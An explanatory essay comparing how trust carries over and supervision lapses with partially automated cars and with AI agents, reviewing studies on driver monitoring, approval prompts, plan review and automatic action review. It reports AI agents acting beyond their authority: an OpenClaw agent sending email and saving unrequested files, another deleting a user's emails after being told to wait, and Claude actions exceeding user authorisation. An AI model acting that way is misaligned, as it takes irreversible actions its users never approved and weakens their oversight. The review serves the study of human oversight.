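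Students also gave the email the lowest success rating, so some of the drop in trust could reflect a worse result. However, they may have rated it low because the agent sent it without showing it to them.

### Delegation regret

All 20 students said the missing confirmation step was the riskiest part of the email task, and 18 wanted a preview. Most still thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for when a user accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without explicit authorisation.

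The email is a debatable example, because the task was to have the agent send it. One student admitted telling OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for human review first. The schedule task fits the definition better, because the agent saved a file that nobody had asked for, and eight students were surprised to find it. The researchers also inferred regret from students' comments and the accompanying success ratings, rather than asking about it directly.

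Delegation regret might be a sign that the students carried over a habit from chatbots. A chatbot user can safely ask for an email without having decided on every detail, because she will see the draft before sending it. If the students gave OpenClaw the same kind of instruction and expected to see a draft first, their habit was no longer safe. Their low trust came afterwards, when they had learned that the agent doesn't stop to show a draft.

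The study's main weakness for the second premise is that students rated their trust after seeing the agent act, so nobody knows how much they trusted it to send email beforehand. Before the session, 15 of the 20 had already listed security and unintended actions among their concerns. But the study had no group without chatbot experience. Such a group might have trusted the agent even less, which would mean that some trust had carried over.

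The study's sample was small, technically skilled and from one university, and a single session can't show how people's reactions change once an agent has sent fifty emails without trouble. The version of OpenClaw in the study sends email without showing it to the user first, so participants were partly reacting to that design. Pochampally and colleagues argue that participants would have objected more strongly with real emails than they did with a test account. That seems likely for a first email, but the objections might fade with use.

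Wanting an approval prompt also does not mean someone will supervise well. Students did not think the email needed significantly more supervision than the other tasks (2.60, against 2.05 to 2.35), and the study did not measure how carefully they checked anything. Most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment let a dangerous command through even though they had approval prompts.

### Belief in ability and permission to act

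These results seem to conflict with Biswas and colleagues' finding that beliefs about an AI's accuracy partly carry over from one task to the next. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that both can be true, because people may carry over a general sense of how competent an agent is while deciding separately what it may do without asking. Of the 20 students, 14 called OpenClaw more capable than ordinary chatbots and 18 called it riskier.

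A user can believe equally in an agent's ability on two tasks and still have good reason to check its work on only one. Suppose she thinks the agent makes a serious mistake in 5% of its emails. Reading an email takes her one minute and catches 80% of such mistakes, and each one she misses takes an hour to fix. Reading then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes per email, which is more than the minute it takes. Now suppose the agent is equally accurate at finding files, and checking takes as long and catches the same share of mistakes, but a mistake takes only five minutes to fix. Checking then saves an average of only 0.2 minutes per file, so it isn't worth the minute.

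Suppose that good experience with a chatbot lowers her estimate of the agent's error rate on email from 5% to 4%. She now trusts the agent more, but she keeps reading its emails because reading still saves her 1.9 minutes. She would stop only if her estimate fell below about 2%. Carried-over trust is therefore most dangerous for people who already think an agent almost never makes mistakes, or who underestimate how much harm a mistake would do.

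The students' ratings don't fit this account perfectly, because both their trust in the agent and their willingness to let it act alone fell on the email task. A single question about trust can't show whether they doubted the agent's writing or its judgement about when to stop.

Software can also get permission to do more than the user trusts it to do. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, an approval prompt may include an "Always allow" option, which lets ChatGPT take supported future actions in the same account without asking again. A user who chooses it for one harmless change may also be allowing kinds of change she has never seen the system make. OpenAI does not offer this option for actions that need an extra safety review, and a more limited option covers only low-risk actions.

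Users can also grant access more gradually. In *OpenAI's Dots*, Voorhees (2026) describes his first days with a Dot, which at first could access only its own virtual computer and asked for more access as his tasks required it. He writes that the requests felt natural and helped him get comfortable with letting it do more. His comfort came from using the Dot itself, so it isn't evidence that trust carried over from chatbots. But if he gave it access to one account because it had behaved well in another, his trust carried over between tasks with the same agent.

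### Stated preferences and logged behaviour

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much of an everyday task they would want AI to do if it could do all of it. Each person judged nine of 45 tasks. Those who had already used AI for a task wanted slightly more of that task automated, by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, but how often they used language models in general made no significant difference.

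We would expect this if experience carried over only within the same kind of task. But people who like handing a particular chore to AI would probably want to give it to either a chatbot or an agent, even if using the chatbot had no effect on their willingness to use the agent. The analysis also compared people with equal trust in the agent, so it leaves out any increase in delegation that occurs because chatbot use makes people trust agents more. General chatbot use could therefore matter more than the result suggests.

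For communication, respondents chose to hand over "the entire amount" in 25.3% of cases, more than in any of the other eight areas of life. When Wheeler and colleagues asked in an open question how the AI should do a task, respondents explicitly kept review, approval or the final say for a person in only 8.8% of usable answers. This contrasts sharply with the Virginia Tech students. The survey covered other tasks and never directly asked about approval, but people may also not think to ask for a preview until they have watched an agent act without one.

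People may behave less cautiously than the students' ratings suggest. Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, logged what 73 undergraduates did on a website for managing posts and user accounts. A third of them had only the ordinary menus. The rest also had an AI assistant, and half of these were told to rely on it as much as possible. Students with the assistant sent it an average of 0.39 messages per task, both when they had to delete something and when they only had to look something up, so they showed no sign of keeping the destructive tasks for themselves.

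Dizon and colleagues call this result inconclusive, because the number of messages doesn't show how careful a request was. The researchers had also built the website for the study, so a wrong deletion did the students little harm, and the page showed them the result after each successful action. About half of the variation in how much people used the assistant came from stable differences between individuals, and Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their survey of developers. Someone who delegates freely to an agent might have delegated just as freely if they had never used a chatbot.

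### A test inbox and a real one

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent began deleting email from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, without her approval. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks and gained her trust on small tasks before she gave it her real inbox. According to TechBriefly (2026), she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was running on. Ahmed writes that she later called the episode a "rookie mistake".

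All of these accounts rest on Yue's own posts. TechBriefly reports more than 200 deleted emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails.

Yue's explanation is that the real inbox was too large. A language model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, and when a long session reaches that limit, the agent's software compresses earlier material. Yue said her instruction to wait was lost in the compression. She wasn't certain this was the whole cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find, but might have missed something.

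The weeks on the test inbox were good evidence that the agent could sort mail and would wait for approval in a short session. But if the small inbox never filled the available space, those weeks didn't test how the agent would behave after compression.

Yue used the same agent for the same kind of work in both inboxes, so her trust in it grew rather than transferred from a chatbot. Her case also differs from complacency as it is usually described, because she had asked to approve every deletion and noticed the problem while it was happening. Her trust seems to have affected what she let the agent access more than how closely she watched it.

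So the fourth premise holds only in part. Reading a list of proposed deletions would have prevented the harm, but that was the check that failed. Approving a plan beforehand wouldn't have helped either, since the plan was to wait. If she had been at the computer, she could have stopped the agent sooner, but only after it had deleted some mail. A trial on a copy of the full inbox would probably have exposed the fault without losing any real mail. If the agent had had permission to read mail but not delete it, losing her instruction would have done no harm.

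## Vehicle designs that keep drivers supervising

A user can make an agent's mistakes less harmful by limiting its permissions, but a Level 2 car must be able to steer and brake. Carmakers can restrict these functions to certain roads and speeds. Beyond that, they depend on the driver to supervise. To keep her supervising, they can try to change what she believes about the car, show her clearly which mode is on, or influence her behaviour regardless of what she believes.

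| Measure | Step it acts on | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Behaviour, whatever the driver believes | Glances, hand positions and responses to alerts |
| Shared steering | Behaviour, and perhaps belief | Mostly what owners say they would do |
| Mode displays | Awareness of the active mode | Messages answered in a simulator, and interviews |
| Training | Belief about the system | Mostly quizzes and ratings, with behaviour in a few experiments |

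All four measures could help a driver who trusts her car too much, whether that trust came from using cruise control earlier or from driving her current car. But the researchers did not set out to test whether the measures stop trust from carrying over, so their results are relevant mainly to the third premise, that trust reduces supervision.

### How driver monitoring works

The Fords in the two fatal BlueCruise crashes each had a camera that tracked the driver's eyes and head. According to the NTSB's report on the crashes, the cars' alerts escalate in four steps.

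1. When the driver has looked away from the road for 5 seconds without a break, a warning appears on the instrument panel. A chime accompanies it unless she is already looking at the panel.
2. If the first warning was silent and she still hasn't looked up 3 seconds later, the car adds the chime.
3. If she keeps looking away, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration.
4. If that fails too, the car brakes to about 6 mph or to a complete stop.

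In BlueCruise's hands-on mode, the car also checks for slight turns of the wheel and first warns the driver after 15 seconds without any. Tesla's Autopilot penalizes drivers who stay disengaged for too long by slowing the car and then locking them out of the system.

Driver monitoring requires drivers to look up when the chime sounds, even if they are certain that the car will stop for any obstacle. Because it doesn't require them to doubt the car, it may leave their overtrust intact, so that they look away again as soon as the alert ends.

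### What Ford's system missed

The NTSB found two important gaps in Ford's system. One was that looking at the road for only 0.2 seconds restarted the 5-second timer, so a driver could look away most of the time without an alert. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver glanced briefly at the road three times, and each glance reset the timer. The NTSB estimates that he was looking away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

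The system also could not distinguish between a driver looking at the road and one looking at an object in front of it. After the Philadelphia crash, investigators put a test driver in a car of the same model and had him look at a phone in his line of sight to the road. The system consistently recorded him as watching the road. Ford designed the system to detect only distraction, so it would not have recognised that the Philadelphia driver was drunk.

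Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars, has stricter standards and gives its top ratings only to cars whose driver monitoring meets them.

| | Ford's system in the two crashes | Euro NCAP's requirements |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not detected | Detected when they add up to 10 seconds within 30 |
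| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated looks away |
| Phone in the line of sight | Counted as watching the road | Phone use detected |

The San Antonio driver's 14 to 20 seconds of looking away from the road were well over the European limit of 10, so a system that met that limit would probably have detected the pattern, unless he had looked at the road for two full seconds in between. Another warning might not have saved the Honda's driver, because the Ford's driver had already received two alerts in the last half minute and had gone back to the screen.

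In letters in April 2026, the NTSB asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, to require better driver monitoring in all new cars with Level 2 systems. The NTSB said the monitoring should warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up over time, distinguish watching the road from looking at a phone held in front of the road, and time its alerts to keep glances away as short as possible. It asked Ford to make the same changes in its new cars.

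It also asked Ford to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to limit speeding. These changes would reduce the harm when supervision fails, although emergency braking was already on in both crashes and did not activate.

The NTSB, which can only make recommendations, asked NHTSA in 2020 to develop standards for driver monitoring and then require carmakers to meet them. By 2026, NHTSA had done research but had made no such rule. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026.

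### What drivers learn from the alerts

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Finding windows of opportunity* that the first-time Autopilot users IIHS followed for a month had learned the sequence of alerts and found times when they could do other things.

The researchers also conclude, more hopefully, that drivers who can learn a system's rules could learn safer habits from a stricter system. Autopilot's reminders in that study depended on the steering wheel, so drivers learned to respond with the wheel. If a car required drivers to look at the road for two seconds, they might learn to do so, which would at least be closer to supervising. This inference is reasonable, but the study did not test a stricter system.

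Even perfect gaze monitoring would show only that a driver is looking at a stopped car, not whether she expects her own car to brake. In Victor and colleagues' test-track experiments, some drivers hit an obstacle while looking at it.

### Safeguard ratings

IIHS rates how well partial automation guards against inattention and misuse. To earn the top rating of "good", a system must monitor the driver's gaze and hands, use several kinds of escalating alerts, and involve the driver in automatic lane changes, among other requirements. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) gives the results for 14 systems from nine makers, and PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024) names the systems.

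| Rating, March 2024 | Number of systems | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 | None |
| Acceptable | 1 | Lexus Teammate |
| Marginal | 2 | GM Super Cruise, Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-Link |
| Poor | 11 | Ford BlueCruise, Tesla Autopilot and others |

The ratings describe a system's design, so they do not show whether drivers of better-rated cars watch the road more or crash less. The NTSB notes that IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports rated some of the same vehicles differently. It also says that both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other makers' systems, which is hard to reconcile with the "poor" rating from March 2024.

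### Sharing the steering

The NTSB considers warnings a limited remedy and prefers designs that give the driver a reason to stay involved. With cooperative steering, for example, the system stays on when the driver makes small adjustments within the lane. BlueCruise and ProPILOT Assist work this way, while Super Cruise and Autopilot stop centring the car when the driver steers.

IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes an online survey of 1,260 regular users of these four makers' systems. Respondents watched videos from the driver's point of view and answered whether they would steer to one side of the lane and whether they would hold the wheel. One video showed an empty road. In the other two, the car passed a pickup with a trailer that either was touching the lane line or had been weaving across it.

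On the empty road, the two groups gave similar answers about holding the wheel. Owners of cooperative systems were 40% less likely to say they would drive past the steady pickup without holding the wheel, and 48% less likely with the weaving pickup. They were also 26% to 36% more likely to say they would steer to one side, depending on the video.

Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that a system that switches off whenever drivers steer discourages them from steering, because they then have to turn it back on. Drivers' beliefs about the design don't seem to explain the difference, since owners in both groups tended to think their system stayed on when they steered. If Mueller is right, cooperative steering changes drivers' habits without first changing their beliefs.

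Hands-free driving doesn't easily explain the difference either, because each group included one system that allowed it and one that didn't. A difference in trust might explain it, since users of Super Cruise and Autopilot in the earlier IIHS survey were much more comfortable than ProPILOT users with treating their cars as self-driving. Owners of the two non-cooperative systems may therefore have been more willing to leave the wheel alone for reasons unrelated to steering.

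All these results are also about what people would do. The BlueCruise crashes provide a little evidence of actual behavior. The system let both drivers steer along with it, but the San Antonio driver was not touching the wheel, and the Philadelphia driver seemed to be resting her forearms on it.

Shared steering may also affect what drivers believe about the system. The NTSB cites research by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura on systems that yield to a lighter push on the wheel. These systems keep the car less precisely in the centre of its lane, and drivers can feel the imperfection, which discourages overreliance. This benefit is limited to systems that require hands on the wheel.

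### Lights that show the active mode

A clearer display could help a driver who thinks Level 3 is on when the car is at Level 2. In one simulator experiment, 32 drivers switched between manual driving, Level 2 and Level 3 on a 15-minute route. Icons always showed the active mode. On some drives, lights on the steering wheel, below the windshield and in the footwell also showed it, with white for manual driving, blue for Level 2 and cyan for Level 3.

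Each person drove the route three times, once with icons alone, once with steady lights as well, and once with lights that also blinked at each change. On every drive, they received a riddle by text message once at Level 2 and once during manual driving, when they were supposed to ignore it.

At Level 2, drivers answered 10 riddles with icons alone, 7 with blinking lights and 5 with steady lights, but these differences were not statistically significant. The lights also did not significantly change trust or mental workload. Some of the lights were poorly chosen, since only four people noticed those in the footwell and seven found blue and cyan too hard to tell apart.

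Most of the drivers who answered a riddle at the wrong time said they had known they shouldn't, but felt confident enough to do it and thought the task was simple. So the display had mostly made the mode clear to them. They answered 22 riddles at Level 2 and only two in manual driving, which suggests that they relied on the car to drive while they typed.

This evidence is behavioural, but it comes from a simulator, where drivers faced no risk of injury from a crash. It suggests that mode displays can reduce mode confusion but won't help when a driver knows the mode and trusts the car too much.

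### Limits or responsibility

Training tries to correct the belief itself, but it can also make the belief less accurate. In Körber and colleagues' simulator experiment, an introduction that played down take-overs raised drivers' trust.

Teaching drivers what the car cannot do is an incomplete alternative, because the list is long and people learn only part of it. DeGuzman and Donmez cite a study by Singer and Jenness in which drivers received training on a test car's abilities and limits. Most then knew that it might perform poorly in heavy rain or where lane markings had faded. But a majority still thought it would avoid a collision if the car ahead braked hard or if they came up behind a slow motorcycle. The car could not be relied on to avoid a collision in either situation.

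A shorter message is that the driver is responsible and must keep watching, whatever the car can do. DeGuzman and Donmez (2022), in *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations*, compared the two approaches by showing each of 61 people a video about either the system's limits or the driver's responsibility. Participants then watched 16 dashcam clips, and in half of them, the driver needed to take over. For each clip, they reported whether they would intervene and how much they trusted the system.

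Both videos lowered trust in the clips that called for a take-over, and the groups did not differ significantly in knowledge or in appropriate plans to intervene. But the limits video also caused some undertrust. People who saw it trusted the system less even in clips where it could cope, and were inclined to take over whether or not they needed to. DeGuzman (2023), in *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, also reports that in interviews, training on limits seemed to reduce interest in the systems among people who had never used them.

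Those results come from ratings and stated plans. A later experiment, *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024), measured what drivers did in a simulator. One group was trained on the automation's limits, another was trained on the driver's responsibility, and a third received no training. All three drove with a system that monitored their attention. When there was no sign of a hazard ahead, the responsibility group took fewer long glances (3 seconds or more) at a second task than each of the other two groups.

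Drivers trained on limits took over more slowly when an event occurred than both the responsibility group and the untrained group. They may have waited to see whether the situation matched something on their list, though this is only a guess. The responsibility group's clearest advantage over the untrained group was therefore in where drivers looked. The responsibility group also did better in situations its training had covered, for example by looking longer at early signs of trouble, so part of the benefit may have come from the specific examples rather than the general message.

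The timing of training may also matter. In DeGuzman and Donmez's survey, people who had never used these systems trusted them less if they knew more about what the systems could and couldn't do. Among owners, knowledge was not associated with trust. If owners rely on their own experience instead, a warning about limits may affect trust more before the first drive than after a year of trouble-free driving. But the survey included only 102 owners, too few to rule out a weak link.

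### Practice with rare situations

Drivers could also learn a system's limits by encountering them safely. The AAA Foundation's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality* (2023) describes a simulator study of 16 people who had never used adaptive cruise control. They drove four times, about a week apart, and each drive included five situations that could test the system's limits. One group encountered only routine situations, such as a slow vehicle ahead, while the other also encountered rare ones, such as a vehicle straddling two lanes.

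Both groups came to understand the system better, but the group that had encountered rare cases scored higher throughout. The routine group needed all four sessions to reach the level the other group reached after one. This fits the first premise, since a record of ordinary driving contains little information about rare conditions. Practice with rare cases could also help drivers remember what they learn. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement*, cite a finding by Beggiato and colleagues that drivers tend to forget limits they have read about but never encountered.

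However, with only 16 people, a few quick learners in one group could have produced the difference. The published gains are in questionnaire scores about cruise control, and do not show that drivers would watch the road more closely or expect less of a car that also steers.

Zhang and colleagues' own experiment was less favourable to simulator practice. They divided 36 middle-aged and older drivers who had never used cruise control or lane keeping into three equal groups. One group read extracts from owners' manuals, one studied an illustrated summary of the systems and their limits on a tablet, and one practised eight difficult situations in a simulator.

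All three groups scored much better on a quiz after training and kept most of the gain until a drive about a week later. Immediately after training, the summary group had gained 18 percentage points more than the manual group on multiple-choice questions, but this advantage was no longer statistically significant by the later test. On true-or-false questions, the simulator group at first gained 17 points less than the manual group. One might expect simulator practice to help more on the road than in a quiz.

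During a highway drive of about 37 minutes, the summary group switched on lane keeping 1.4 times as often as the manual group, and cruise control 1.45 times as often. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as safer use. But a system has to go off before a driver can switch it on again, so frequent activation could mean that drivers took over at the right moments or that the system kept turning itself off. The researchers recorded how often drivers switched the systems on and how long they stayed on, but not whether drivers watched the road. An experimenter also sat in the car and could help.

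Any benefit of training also depends on drivers receiving it. According to the AAA Foundation's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2026), most drivers neither seek nor get formal instruction and learn mainly by trial and error. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that a dealer spends about 30 minutes handing over a new car. A short message about responsibility would fit into that time more easily than a full list of limits or four sessions in a simulator, but unlike driver monitoring, it would miss anyone who borrows the car or buys it second-hand.

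## Software designs that make users reassess an agent

An agent can usually wait for its user's judgement, but a car at motorway speed can't stop each time it needs the driver's judgement. Software designers can therefore make users reassess an agent before they first use it, when they hand over a job, while it works, or when they decide whether to accept a result. Designers can also let users undo some of the damage an agent causes. Designs that act before first use most directly address trust carried over from a simpler tool. Designs that act later could help anyone who supervises too little, whatever the reason.

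### Before first use

Giving the agent a different name, voice or screen might stop the programmer from judging it and her completion tool as one product. Lopez and colleagues tested voices in a smart home. With four separate voices, people lost trust only in the faulty room, but the voices made no significant difference to how much people used each room. The idea that separate screens for suggesting and acting would help is an extrapolation from that result. The four assistants also did the same kind of job, whereas the programmer has to distinguish a tool that suggests from one that acts.

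Another option is a notice that an AI's reliability differs by task. Biswas and colleagues discuss how designers might calibrate people's expectations, but their experiment did not test a notice. The wording would probably matter. In the earlier example based on their results, carry-over from a first task led a user to expect 62% accuracy on a new task when the true figure was 30%. A general warning that made her disregard the first task would lower her expectation only to its usual 50%. To get her close to 30%, the notice would have to give the actual figure, which the company may not know for her database.

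Older research suggests that even an accurate notice can leave people's behavior largely unchanged, or can make them rely on a system more. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped people calibrate their confidence in its reliability but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice. In a 2008 study of an aid for identifying targets in combat, people who knew how reliable the aid was trusted it and relied on it more than people who didn't know.

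### Approving a plan

With plan approval, the agent writes down its intended steps, and the user accepts, edits or rejects them before the work starts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether this helps people trust an agent appropriately. In the study, 248 people used an agent built on GPT-3.5 for six simulated everyday jobs. One group could only watch, one could edit the plans, one could correct the agent's actions step by step, and one could do both. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct outcome.

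The table shows results for the group that could only watch. The trust column gives the share of people who said they trusted the plan, converted from the study's calibration scores.

| Job | Researchers' rating of the plan (1–5) | Trusted the plan | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
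| Book flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

Trust stayed between 79% and 94%, while success ranged from 0% to 98%. The currency job always failed because one step of the plan contained two transactions and the software turned each step into a single action. The trip job usually failed because the agent, while carrying out the plan, tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. The plan itself was sound, so nobody could have found the problem by reading it.

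Editing the plans did not help people tell good ones from bad. He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated when someone trusted a top-rated plan or distrusted a lower-rated one. The average was about 0.50 in all four groups, the same score someone would get by trusting all six original plans, because three of them were flawed. The measure is debatable, since it treats trust in the credit-card plan as a mistake, although that plan worked 78% of the time, and trust in the trip plan as correct. But the comparison with actual results in the table is no more encouraging.

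Editing also made good plans worse. The average rating of the three sound plans fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Among people who could not correct the agent's actions, being able to edit the plan lowered success at setting the alarms from 95% to 75% and raised success at the currency job only from 0% to 10%. Correcting actions as they happened helped more with the trip, where success rose from 6% to 23%. People who edited plans reported more mental effort, more frustration and less confidence in the plans, and they did not become better at judging them.

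No participant stood to lose real money. The three jobs with flawed plans were also the ones people had rated as riskier, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a flaw from the effect of risk. A current agent would write better plans than GPT-3.5 did, but people may find a flaw harder to notice when it appears in one plan out of fifty than in one out of two.

### Waypoint

In the experiment, people had to find a plan's weak points on their own. Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, a code editor extension, to direct reviewers of coding plans to such points. Of the ten practitioners they interviewed beforehand, six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or passed through the review. One had skipped a section that would have saved 30 minutes of work if read.

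A review with Waypoint has four steps.

1. The agent reads the project and drafts a plan. The plan lists what the agent inspected and what it could not reach.
2. The plan labels each important assumption by its support: evidence in the project, an outside source, a test still to come, or nothing. It also highlights unusual decisions, and each phase ends with checks that will show whether the work is done.
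3. The developer can comment on a passage, reject an assumption, edit the text or add a check, and the agent revises the plan.
4. The agent starts to write code only when the developer accepts the plan.

Waypoint treats an assumption as accepted unless the developer rejects it. Felder and colleagues chose this default because requiring a click on every assumption might have brought back the rubber-stamping they wanted to avoid.

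In one study, 16 developers each planned one feature with Waypoint and another with the plan mode built into Claude Code or Codex. Agents carried out all 32 accepted plans.

| | Built-in plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for review and revision | 8.2 min | 18.0 min |
| Requests for tests, checks or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrections or additions to what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
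| Accepted requests that the agent followed | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Trust in the planning tool (1–5) | 3.25 | 3.81 |
| Willingness to let the agent carry out the plan (1–5) | 3.38 | 3.88 |

With Waypoint, developers asked for more of the things that matter, and agents followed more of their requests than with built-in planning. Felder and colleagues tested Waypoint only as a whole, so agents may have followed more requests because Waypoint instructs them to verify their work against the checks. Six of the seven requests that agents ignored after built-in planning concerned tests, final verification or working in small increments.

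It is harder to judge whether the rise in trust was justified. After using Waypoint, developers did not score significantly better on a quiz about the project and their plan, yet they were more willing to let the agent proceed. They gave these ratings before any code existed, so they can't have been responding to the better follow-through. The researchers also didn't plant flaws in the plans, so the study can't show whether Waypoint made people trust sound plans more than unsound ones. All 32 implementations passed every test of the requested features, including one that left out the planned web and mobile changes.

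Waypoint took about ten minutes longer per plan. If a missed flaw takes an hour to repair, Waypoint makes up for the extra time only if it prevents such a flaw in about one plan in six.

### Why people approve prompts by habit

If nearly all approval requests are harmless, users who approve them without reading nearly always get the same good result as users who read carefully. One practitioner told Felder and colleagues about being trained by repeated confirmations to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, cite research in which people also paid less attention to security warnings after seeing them repeatedly.

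The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts and the 93% rate in an earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, both fit this account. Anthropic's experiment with a planted dangerous command is better evidence.

Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point switched off permission checks or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weaknesses in user review contributed to the problems in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them, the user had allowed actions to run without prompts. According to the paper, users do this because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

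In 31 reports, the prompt left out information the user needed. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains, which even an attentive user can't see from the prompt. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a similar problem across products. The most informative displays, such as previews that mark each changed line, accompany file edits, while most command prompts show only one raw line of text.

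Some evidence links better information to better checking. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected line-by-line changes were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files without a close look. But this may be because careful people are more likely both to inspect changes and to scrutinize what they approve.

### Asking less often

Most developers do not want a prompt for every action. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted check-ins only when something risky or unexpected happened. In Wu and colleagues' larger survey, 65% wanted a check-in before changes to critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted one when their instructions were ambiguous. Users may still want check-ins during a task rather than only at the end. In an experiment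 by Zhou and colleagues, cited in *Hedwig*, 81% of 48 users preferred intermediate checkpoints.

Hedwig is a coding agent that adjusts how often it asks the developer before acting. A developer can set hard rules, such as a folder the agent must never change. For everything else, a statistical model scores each proposed action using 13 features, including the size of the change, whether it affects security, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. In a demonstration, Hedwig carried out actions silently if they scored above 0.90, carried out those between 0.20 and 0.90 but listed them for later inspection, and stopped to ask about anything lower. The scores change after each of the developer's decisions.

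This design keeps trust fairly specific. Five approvals for one utility file make Hedwig less likely to ask about that file, but refusals for another file make it more cautious with that one. A developer can also withdraw permission for one kind of change without resetting everything else.

Hedwig learns from approvals, but people approve by habit. Suppose a kind of action is either always safe or always dangerous, and a user approves every safe request. If she also approves 86% of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, each approval multiplies the odds that the action is safe by 1/0.86, or about 1.16, so five approvals only about double the odds. If she instead caught 80% of dangerous requests, each approval would multiply the odds by 5, and five approvals would multiply them by more than 3,000. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend that software not treat repeated approvals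 as a stable preference. Hedwig also records how carefully a developer reviews changes, which could reduce the problem if the record is accurate.

Shukla and colleagues have not yet tested Hedwig with users. They gave it invented decision histories and had it make 11 changes to a small program. With a cautious developer's history, it asked about six changes, including all four that an AI judge rated as needing approval. Claude Code, with the same preferences in a written instruction file, asked about only two of the four. With a permissive developer's history, Hedwig asked four times when the judge rated asking as unnecessary. These numbers come from one run of each system. Hedwig also doesn't yet account for whether an action is reversible.

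Claude Code's auto mode reduces prompts in another way, by having a second AI model review actions. In Anthropic's experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it would have allowed. The dangerous commands in the experiment were obvious, and real ones can be subtler. In an earlier Anthropic evaluation, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, and it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

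Automatic review replaces some of the user's supervision without making her reassess the agent. This may be an improvement if she was supervising badly, but she then has to decide how far to trust the reviewing model too.

Users could also write rules in advance about which consequences they will accept. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment in which Yan compared such rules with approving each action and with automated review. Among 113 people supervising a simulated day of an agent's work, the users' rules blocked fewer overreaching actions than either alternative. People had explicitly approved most of those actions while the agent was running.

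### Making people pause before they accept

Cognitive forcing functions make people think before accepting an AI's answer, for example by asking them to answer first or making them wait. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that such designs reduced overreliance compared with showing an explanation next to the AI's answer. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

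A trust calibration cue appears only when a person's behaviour suggests that she trusts a system too much or too little. Okamura and Yamada tested this in 2020 with 116 people who inspected roads for potholes in a drone simulator. They could inspect by eye or rely on automatic inspection, which was less reliable in some weather. When they relied on it too much, the software showed a simple cue, which improved their calibration. The method needs a good estimate of how reliable the machine is at that moment. The experimenters had one because they controlled the simulator, but there may be no such estimate for an agent that is moving an unfamiliar database.

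Later results with language models suggest that more text is not enough to make people think. Felder and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sunnie Kim and others in which explanations made people accept more answers, whether right or wrong, while links to sources helped them rely on the model more appropriately. He, Demartini and Gadiraju cite research on fact-checking in which convincing explanations led people to rely too much on a model that was wrong. In their own experiment, they expected plan editing to put people in a critical frame of mind, as debugging does. This is close to the idea of cognitive forcing, but plan editing didn't improve calibration.

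Making an agent's work easier to check might work better than making it harder to accept. Felder and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and others in which people over-relied on an AI less often when engaging with the task took less effort. A programmer who can count the records in both databases with one click has less reason to rely on the agent's summary.

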